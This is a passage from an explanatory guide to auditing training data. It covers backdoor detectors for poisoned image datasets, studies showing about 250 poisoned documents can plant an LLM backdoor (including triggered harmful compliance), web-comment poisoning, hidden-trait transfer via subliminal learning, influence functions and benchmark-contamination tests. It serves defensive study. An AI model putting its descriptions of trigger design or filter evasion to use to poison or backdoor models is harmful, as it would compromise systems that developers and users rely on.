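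The estimator's guarantee assumes that the representations of clean items follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and it requires far more items than a typical class contains. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 numbers per representation and only 5,000 images per class, so they first reduced the number of dimensions. No single number of dimensions worked for every attack, and SPECTRE chooses one automatically. It also identifies the target class, but the auditor still has to estimate the share of items that are poisoned.

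The table below shows attack success rates in percent on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a single altered pixel. The researchers retrained the network after each removal.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned images, the attack was more successful after either of the two older methods was used than with no defence. Both methods deleted mostly clean images, so the poison became a larger share of what remained. Hayase and colleagues used their own version of clustering, which removed a random sample from the suspect cluster, so these results do not test the full procedure that Chen and colleagues published.

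### How do the detectors compare?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested the three methods on eight versions of poisoned CIFAR-10 data. After removing suspects and retraining, they added the trigger to every test image and measured how many the network still classified correctly. A network without a backdoor would score about 86%. The table shows four of the eight tests:

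| Poison, as a share of the dataset | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, test 1 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, test 3 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 45.3 |
| Plausible labels, 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| Plausible labels, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 |

SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the poison in its inventors' experiments, barely helped here. The plain spectral method did best, especially when the poisoned images had plausible labels. This is surprising, because *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such clean-label poison as the kind that defeats plain spectral filters. In Hayase and colleagues' earlier tests against one clean-label attack, the spectral method had removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were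 125. Performance evidently depends on the network, the trigger and the amount of poison, so success on one attack is weak evidence about another.

A larger comparison supports this. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on up to twelve attacks in each of three image collections. On every collection, each of the eight existing detectors found less than 80% of the poisoned images in at least one attack. One of them, confusion training, found every poisoned image in four of the CIFAR-10 attacks and none in two others. Another, SPECTRE, found an average of 86% in CIFAR-10 and 66% in each of the other two collections, even though the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

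The ninth detector, their own SCR, found at least 98% of the poison in every test. It needs a small set of trusted images, 30 per class by default. It takes each suspect image's representation and subtracts the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that best matches it. This removes much of the ordinary variation between images, such as the differences between one bird and another. SCR then looks for a class in which many of the remainders point the same way. It flagged nothing in unpoisoned collections.

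SCR's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.96%, but it normally flags images in only one of the ten classes, so it discards roughly a fifth of the clean images in that class. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, it caught 491 and also flagged about 505 clean ones, a precision of 49%. Retraining on the remaining images brought the average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images. SCR's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the method assumes that the attacker targets a single class.

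### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the attack or the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify other things in hats as cats. But a dataset could easily contain much the same images and labels without any attack, if it included ordinary photographs of cats in hats. A detector that flags the altered pictures would also have to flag these photographs.

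Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most known types of planted backdoor in networks trained on clean data. A trigger is therefore another feature that helps predict a label, and the data may not show that someone planted it.

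On one view, every defence depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and sound items have separate representations, but researchers have designed attacks that keep them mixed. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned items do not help the network classify ordinary ones, but clean-label items can.

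The argument rules out a universal detector, but not detectors for attacks that meet a stated condition. Khaddaj and colleagues propose one such condition, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength by how much the network's output changes when one more item with that feature is added to the training set. If g(k) is the average output on items with the feature when the training set contains k such items, the strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). A backdoor trigger has to be strong at some value of k, because a network trained without the trigger does not respond to it and a network trained on all the poisoned items does. A natural feature that is stronger still would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so it also deserves attention.

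They tested the condition by planting poison in CIFAR-10 and training 100,000 networks for each of eight tests, each network on a random half of the data. In seven tests, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 0.61, because there was so much poison that the networks learned the trigger completely from half of it, and adding more made no difference. When they used random subsets of 30% instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

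Those figures depend on knowing which images were poisoned. In practice, the method has to search for the strongest feature, and its AUROC then ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one test. Accuracy on triggered images rose from as little as 11% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so automatic deletion could again remove rare but valid items, such as pictures of an unusual breed of dog.

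An auditor can test a detector by planting known poisoned items in a copy of the dataset and counting how many it finds. This measures the detector's recall for attacks the auditor can think of, but not for new attacks designed to evade it. Records of who supplied each item can help with these, because they can distinguish two images that no analysis of the images themselves could tell apart.

### Limiting the influence of each item

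A developer can train the model so that a few bad items cannot change its answers, instead of searching for poison. Certified defences guarantee this mathematically. Khaddaj and colleagues describe methods that divide the training set into parts and train a separate model on each. The simplest version combines the models' answers by vote.

Suppose a developer divides the data into 50 parts and trains a separate model on each, and 31 of the models classify a picture as a bird while 19 classify it as an aeroplane. Each poisoned item that an attacker adds falls into one part, so it can change at most one vote. Five poisoned items could narrow the vote to 26 against 24, but "bird" would still win. This guarantee holds for any trigger and any label, whether or not the poisoned items look unusual, and the developer doesn't have to identify them.

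The method guarantees only that up to a stated number of poisoned items cannot change the answer, which may still be wrong. If models trained on clean data already mistake a picture with a tennis ball in it for a picture of a tennis ball, the vote will produce the same error. The number of items covered varies from one input to the next because it depends on the winning answer's lead in the vote.

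The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. To withstand the 250 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues used, the winning class would need a lead of more than 500 votes. That requires more than 500 models, each trained on fewer than 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many useful features appear in only a few examples, so they are hard to learn from such small subsets. They conclude that certified defences can guarantee good accuracy only against very small amounts of poison.

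Other training methods limit the damage without a guarantee. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes adding a side branch to the network, which learns the easy connection between trigger and label so that the original network does not. The method worked well even when half the data was poisoned. With only 1% poisoned, it still blocked the backdoors, but the branch also learned some useful knowledge, and accuracy on ordinary images was somewhat lower.

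Removing suspected items usually preserves more accuracy than a certified defence, and it gives the auditor specific items to examine. Chen and colleagues, for instance, averaged the pictures in each suspicious cluster so that a person could quickly recognise the stop signs. Identifying the poisoned items can also lead the auditor to their supplier, whose other contributions may need checking. A certified defence is more suitable when an attacker could insert only a handful of items and the developer can accept a less accurate model.

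## How can the text corpora behind language models be inspected?

Most of the text that language models learn from has no labels, so the methods described so far do not apply in their usual form. Confident learning checks recorded labels, and spectral methods search within a class of items. Almost any sentence could belong in a pre-training corpus, the collection of text from which a model first learns.

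The corpora are also too large for anyone to read in full. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open French and English language models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two trillion tokens of English come to about 1.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 50,000 years to read them. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, and people read only samples.

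### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Since a larger corpus would require more poisoned text, scale seemed to protect large models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

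They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

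Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

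The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others, so the smallest was the hardest to poison. With 500 documents, the results for all four sizes overlapped.

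Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

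The main experiment planted a very narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is conspicuous and fairly harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They planted harmful compliance only during fine-tuning, which an attacker could exploit only with access to a much smaller and usually less public dataset. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier research had found harder to plant.

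Souly and colleagues also tested no more than 40 tokens of training text per parameter, while the smallest Gaperon model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on more than 1,300 per parameter. Their results do not establish whether 250 documents would still be enough at that ratio.

### Does theory predict a constant number?

Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analyse a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two overlapping groups of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one group, shifts them by a trigger of strength α and gives them the other group's label. They ask how strong the trigger must be when few points are poisoned.

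The trigger strength an attacker needs depends on whether the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, or works with fixed ones. With fixed features, the model responds only to the shift in the average position of the poisoned points, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the amount of poison. A model that learns features can develop a detector for the trigger itself. The detector's effect grows with the fourth power of the trigger's strength, so the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). If the attacker has 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with fixed features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. Experiments with small networks on synthetic data and three image collections also showed that feature learning makes weaker triggers sufficient.

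The formula still does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. Between the smallest and largest models in the 250-document study, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. The formula would require the trigger to become about 2.2 times stronger, compared with 4.7 times for fixed features. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, and it worked at least as well on the largest model. One possible reason is that an odd phrase, absent from ordinary text, is stronger than necessary at every model size, but the theory deals with shifted points and does not directly measure a phrase's strength.

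In the simplified model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), poisoning a larger share of the training data can strengthen the response to a weak trigger but reduce the response to a strong one, so more poison does not always help the attacker.

If only 0.00016% of the training data were poisoned, any general loss of quality would probably be too small for an auditor to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and the stage of training, whereas standard smoothness assumptions predict a value of 2, which would mean that a tenth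 of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. They used much larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do and did not measure backdoors.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

If 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned, a random sample of a million documents has about a 22% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰). At one minute per document, reading that sample would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document would require a sample of about 12 million, and the reader would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

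If 250 documents in a corpus of about a billion are poisoned, an automatic filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million.

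A second filter could help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first filter's, both would flag about 1,000 clean documents and 202 poisoned ones, few enough for people to read. Real filters' errors are rarely independent, because they all tend to flag unusual text, such as a list of part numbers.

The developer could also delete everything that the first filter flagged. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Automatic deletion is therefore easier to justify here than for small labelled datasets, where rare items are hard to replace. But the million deleted documents might include most of the text in a minority dialect or a technical field, so someone should check a sample of them first. The attacker can also respond by writing 2,500 documents instead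 of 250 or, if the filter is public, by testing drafts against it.

### What does each step of a pipeline catch?

A well-documented pipeline begins with a list of sources and a provenance record for each document, showing where it came from, when it was collected and how it has been processed. These records can expose material from blocked or unknown sources. They are most useful after someone finds a bad document, because the auditor can then retrieve everything else from the same site, account or contractor. File hashes can reveal later changes to a file. In practice, provenance records are often poor. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lists provenance and traceability among the main needs for future research.

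Simple rules then remove pages with too many symbols, heavy repetition or very few words. The Gaperon team used such rules to reduce a French web collection from 5.8 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. It reduced the same French collection further, to 822 billion tokens. The Gaperon team used a technique called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of 13 words and computes 128 short codes from them, in 16 groups of eight. Two documents are treated as likely copies if all eight codes match in at least one group. If s is the number of runs found in both documents divided by the number found in either, the probability of a match is

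P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

This probability is about 95% when s is 0.8 and 6% when s is 0.5. Deduplication therefore removes a message that someone has pasted across thousands of pages, but not a set of documents that express the same idea in different words. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study would probably also have escaped deduplication, because each combined a different extract with different gibberish. Some developers later give extra weight to documents that had many copies, on the theory that people copy good text, as the Gaperon team did for its English data. This weighting could also restore some of the influence of widely copied spam.

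Quality classifiers look for text that is incoherent, badly written or uninformative. For Gaperon, the language model Llama 3.1 70B rated 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. On 10,000 documents, the small model agreed with the large one 81% of the time. It gave a high rating to 77 of the 1,462 documents that the large model had rated low. These figures measure agreement between the two models, so they are little evidence of whether either would detect well-written misinformation. Rating 6.5 billion English documents took about 2,800 GPU hours, which is little computing time for that many documents. This was partly because the classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it could not detect anything further down.

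Godey and colleagues found that quality filters tend to give leaked test questions very high scores, so selecting the best-rated text may also increase the overlap between training data and test sets.

Topic classifiers can identify material that does not belong, such as gambling advertisements in a medical collection, and let developers set a different quality threshold for each subject. The classifiers are not always accurate enough to use. The Gaperon team tried to predict both quality and subject with one model, but dropped the subject labels because the predictions were unsatisfactory.

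A search index lets an auditor find every occurrence of a phrase in trillions of tokens. Godey and colleagues used an existing tool, Infini-gram, to look for leaked test questions in another developer's corpus. An index works well for investigating a known trigger, a false claim or a private telephone number, but it can't help an auditor find a trigger that nobody suspects.

Human review is best at finding common faults that the filters were not designed for. If a broken extraction tool has garbled 1% of the documents from a source, a random sample of 300 documents from that source has a 95% chance of including a garbled one. Reviewers should sample each source separately, because a fault that affects a whole website may be very rare in the corpus overall.

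Researchers can plant known items in a corpus to test the entire inspection process or a single detector. Godey and colleagues put three kinds of harmless poison into the pre-training text of all their models, including invented facts and trigger sequences that switch the language, so that other researchers can test detection methods.

### Text that outsiders add to web pages

Attackers can put text on many websites they don't own by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text could reach a training corpus. To avoid harming real sites, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers. They ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters behind Dolma 3, an open English corpus. The last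 column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

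The overall rate is about 0.13%, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters removed many pages, but not because they detected the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters assess the whole page, so a bad comment can pass if the article is good. Deduplication made no difference. Advertisements did not work for the attacker because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

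Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned documents in a corpus. This estimate may be too low, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a planted comment of about 37 words has perhaps 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need over 8,000 comments rather than 250. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or tokens matters more. Graf and colleagues also note that some sites have protections against automated posting that their method could not detect, and that other developers' filters may remove more or less text.

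They tested the effect on models separately, by mixing in text that favoured one company over another, for example Citroën over Renault. A model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company in 52.5% of comparisons when trained on clean text, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, a further stage of training on example conversations. The two poisoned models then scored 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model after the same tuning. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the largest kept about 14%. This is encouraging, but 1.3 billion parameters is small, and a mild brand preference may fade more easily than a backdoor that ordinary conversations never activate.

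Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A more direct remedy is to separate comments from articles during text extraction, so developers can discard the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare snapshots of a page over time and treat newly added user text as riskier. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how often visitors post.

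### Post-training data

After pre-training, developers post-train a model on much smaller sets of instructions, conversations and worked tasks. Much of this material comes from contractors or public repositories. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how attackers can use this supply chain to hijack coding agents (models that write and run software). Poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. This can do much more harm than gibberish output, because an agent can act on what it has learned before anyone reads its output.

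Smaller datasets are easier to inspect. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one, compared with 22% for the sample of a million web documents. A developer could also read all 100,000. Reading works well when the poisoned examples contain plainly harmful answers, as in the harmful-compliance attack of Souly and colleagues, but less well when each example is a long piece of code with a single dangerous line. A developer who starts from a checkpoint that someone else trained also needs to know who produced it and from what data, and to test how the model behaves, because inspecting the developer's own data cannot reveal poison already in the checkpoint.

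### Tracing a behaviour back to training items

When a model does something strange, an auditor may want to know which training items caused it. The direct method is to remove an item, retrain and compare the results, but repeating this for millions of documents is impossible. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this technique from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The estimated change in the loss on a test item q after removing a training item z is

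ΔL(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training items. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on an item changes as each weight changes, and the Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss. Two items strongly influence each other when training on them would push the weights in similar or opposite directions, after adjusting for curvature.

Suppose a model has one weight, its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is half the squared error. Training sets the weight to the average, 4. An auditor wants to know why the model does badly on a test value of 2. The gradient is 4 − 2 = 2 for the test item and 4 − 10 = −6 for the training value of 10, and H is 1. Removing the 10 should change the test loss by (2 × −6)/4 = −3. Retraining without it gives a weight of 2, and the loss falls from 2 to 0. The formula identifies the harmful item but overstates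 its effect. It is a linear approximation, which works best when one item is a small part of the training data.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of H with much smaller matrices. They also left out some weights. Computing a gradient for every training document still took too much computation, so for some searches they first selected documents that shared distinctive words with the query. In the larger models, the most influential passages were often related to the query by theme and not just by wording.

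These shortcuts can produce wrong answers. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, to models that have not fully converged, and to the possibility that the weights change without a matching change in behaviour. A preliminary search for shared words can also exclude the real cause.

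If 250 similar poisoned documents create a backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the behaviour from the other 249. Individual scores may therefore be small, so an auditor should look for groups of related documents with scores of the same sign. The method also needs an example of the bad behaviour to start from, so it can help explain a backdoor that someone has triggered but cannot search for an unknown one.

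### What reading each item cannot reveal

Training data can teach a model things that do not appear in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither was in the training text. They did this to help dataset owners show that someone had trained a model on their data.

They started with the gradient that training directly on the secret would have produced, then searched for other token sequences whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. Training on these sequences moved the weights much as the secret would have done. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and scores on ordinary tests did not noticeably change. An auditor could not find the secret with a search index or guess it by reading the sequences. A quality filter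 might still reject them, since the optimiser that chose their tokens was not designed to produce good prose. An influence function might rank them highly because it also compares gradients, but only if the auditor already knew the secret.

Text written by one model can pass hidden traits to another model trained on it, without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student", which began as a copy of the same underlying model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful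 answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

No single list contained anything wrong, and language models asked to find the hidden trait in the data did not reliably find it. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different underlying models, which suggests that the trait lies in patterns specific to one model's weights, not in meaning a reader could find. Cloud and colleagues prove that when the two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

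Developers who train on text from other models need to record which model generated each item, which model that one was built on, and any instructions it had. If the generating model later proves faulty, they can remove all of its output, including the parts that look harmless.

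## How is overlap between training data and test questions found?

Overlap is a particular danger in retraining because each new dataset may include test questions. Suppose a language model answers 600 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. Over the next year, people post 200 of the questions online with their answers, and the developer retrains the model on a new crawl of the web. If the new version has memorized those 200 answers and still gets 60% of the other 800 right, its score rises from 60% to 68%, although it is no better at answering new questions.

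A developer who has the training data can search it for the test questions. Outsiders usually have only the model, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether the questions were in its training data.

### Searching the training data

Exact matching compares whole items. Word-sequence matching looks for any run of words, often 13 words long, that appears in both texts. Near-duplicate hashing, such as the MinHash technique used to clean text corpora, estimates how many short runs two texts have in common. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It retrieves the training items closest to the test question, and a person or a language model then compares those items with the question.

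Suppose a test includes the question, "A farm has 12 hens. Each hen lays 5 eggs a week. How many eggs does the farm collect in 4 weeks?" The table shows which methods would find each of four versions of this question in the training data. The results in the hashing column are based on runs of three words and a similarity threshold of 0.7.

| Text in the training data | Exact match | 13-word run | Hashing | Embedding search and comparison |
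|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question after the words "Question 7" | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| The same question with "5 eggs per week" | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| "Twelve chickens each produce five eggs every week. What is the total after four weeks?" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Probably found |
| "A factory has 12 machines. Each machine makes 5 chairs a day. How many chairs does it make in 4 days?" | Missed | Missed | Missed | May be missed |

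Replacing "a" with "per" changes the 11th of the question's 22 words. Every 13-word run includes that word, so the two versions have no 13-word run in common. They still share 17 of their 23 distinct three-word runs, a similarity of 0.74, so hashing finds the match. The paraphrase shares no three-word run with the original, so hashing misses it. The factory question needs the same calculation but has a different subject, so an embedding search may rank it below unrelated questions about farms.

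In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embedding search on the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They embedded all of its post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data, which took about two days on eight GPUs. A language model then judged whether learning to solve a training item would be enough to solve the test question. By this standard, every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

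Thirteen-word matching would have removed only 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. The researchers tried five filtering methods on CodeForces and seven on MBPP, and combining them would have removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures are low partly because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, probably removing the duplicates that were easiest to find. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code is likely to contain such a function.

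Reworded duplicates can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues took half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed 500 reworded versions of them into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the duplicates. So holding back some of a test's questions may not protect it if the rest have leaked. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test, but it scored close to chance there, so this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR.

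Simple searches are still worth running. The same researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in another test, ZebraLogic, in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The developers have since fixed the error. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for very large corpora that also matches similar words, and lists 36 cases of possible overlap that only this softer search flagged. A search for questions can also miss other useful material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions and records of discussions may remain after a developer removes the questions.

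### Near-copies in RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach reviewed the labels in RVL-CDIP and also searched for test pages with a near-copy in the training set. They counted as near-copies both separate scans of the same page and different documents made from the same template, such as two purchase orders on the same form. Image hashing misses many of these pairs because scanning noise and different entries on a form change the hash.

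The researchers used a two-stage filter-and-refine search to find overlap between training and test pages. The filter embedded every page with CLIP, an image network, and selected the ten most similar training pages for each test page. The second stage accepted a pair only if the two images had at least 100 matching points of detail and their extracted texts had a similarity of at least 0.2. On 1,472 pairs that the researchers had judged by hand, this stage accepted 82.9% of the true matches and no false ones. These results may overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same pairs. The 82.9% figure also excludes near-copies that the filter never selected.

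The search found a near-copy for 14,076 of the 40,000 test pages, or 35.2%. The share was 82% for specifications, which often follow a template, and 2% for file folders. *Modular Multimodal Architecture for Document Classification* (2019) had earlier used the text extracted from each page to estimate that there were at most 2,259 duplicate images. The validation set had almost the same rate of near-copies as the test set, so splitting the collection again at random would not solve the problem.

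Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the test pages without a detected near-copy than on the full test. LayoutLMv3, for example, fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. To check whether the remaining pages were harder, Larson and Leach also tested models not trained on RVL-CDIP. The scores of those that used page images changed by −0.1 to +1.4 points, so the pages were not generally harder. But two of the four language models that read only the text lost more than two points, so some of the decline in text-based models may have another cause. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the models, the gap was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

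The full test can be more or less misleading depending on how the model is used. A company that receives the same forms every month can expect many familiar templates, while one with new suppliers should give more weight to the lower scores.

### Testing the model without its data

A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on, so an auditor can treat unusually low loss (high probability) on the test questions as a sign of overlap. A variant called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%. Both methods can produce false positives on predictable text the model hasn't seen.

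*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 11 models whose training data is known. Loss separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of only 0.585, and Min-K% reached 0.599. CoDeC, which places other items from the same dataset before the text being tested, reached 0.961. The added items usually improve the model's predictions on unseen data, but they help little, or even interfere, on data the model was trained on. Lau and colleagues' own version needs only the model's output, not its probabilities, and reached 0.952.

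All the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so these methods may partly be detecting new kinds of text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran a harder test in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applying CoDeC to training and held-out portions of the same four collections. CoDeC flagged both portions every time. It seems to be better at recognising a familiar kind of data than at recognising particular items.

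Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model remembers the order of the questions. The auditor divides the published test into r groups of consecutive questions, called shards. For each shard i, the auditor compares the probability of the original order with that of many shuffled orders:

sᵢ = log p(original order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

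A t-test then checks whether the average difference s̄ is greater than zero:

t = s̄ / (SD(s) / √r)

Suppose four shards have differences of 3, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so t is about 4.9. Without overlap, a value this high would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers used 50 shards.

The test assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source, so a model that has not seen them should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. It also requires access to the model's probabilities. Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. Their method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. Further experiments put the minimum for detection at about four copies. The method is therefore least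 useful for a carefully deduplicated corpus, where only one copy may remain. It is also not designed to detect paraphrases.

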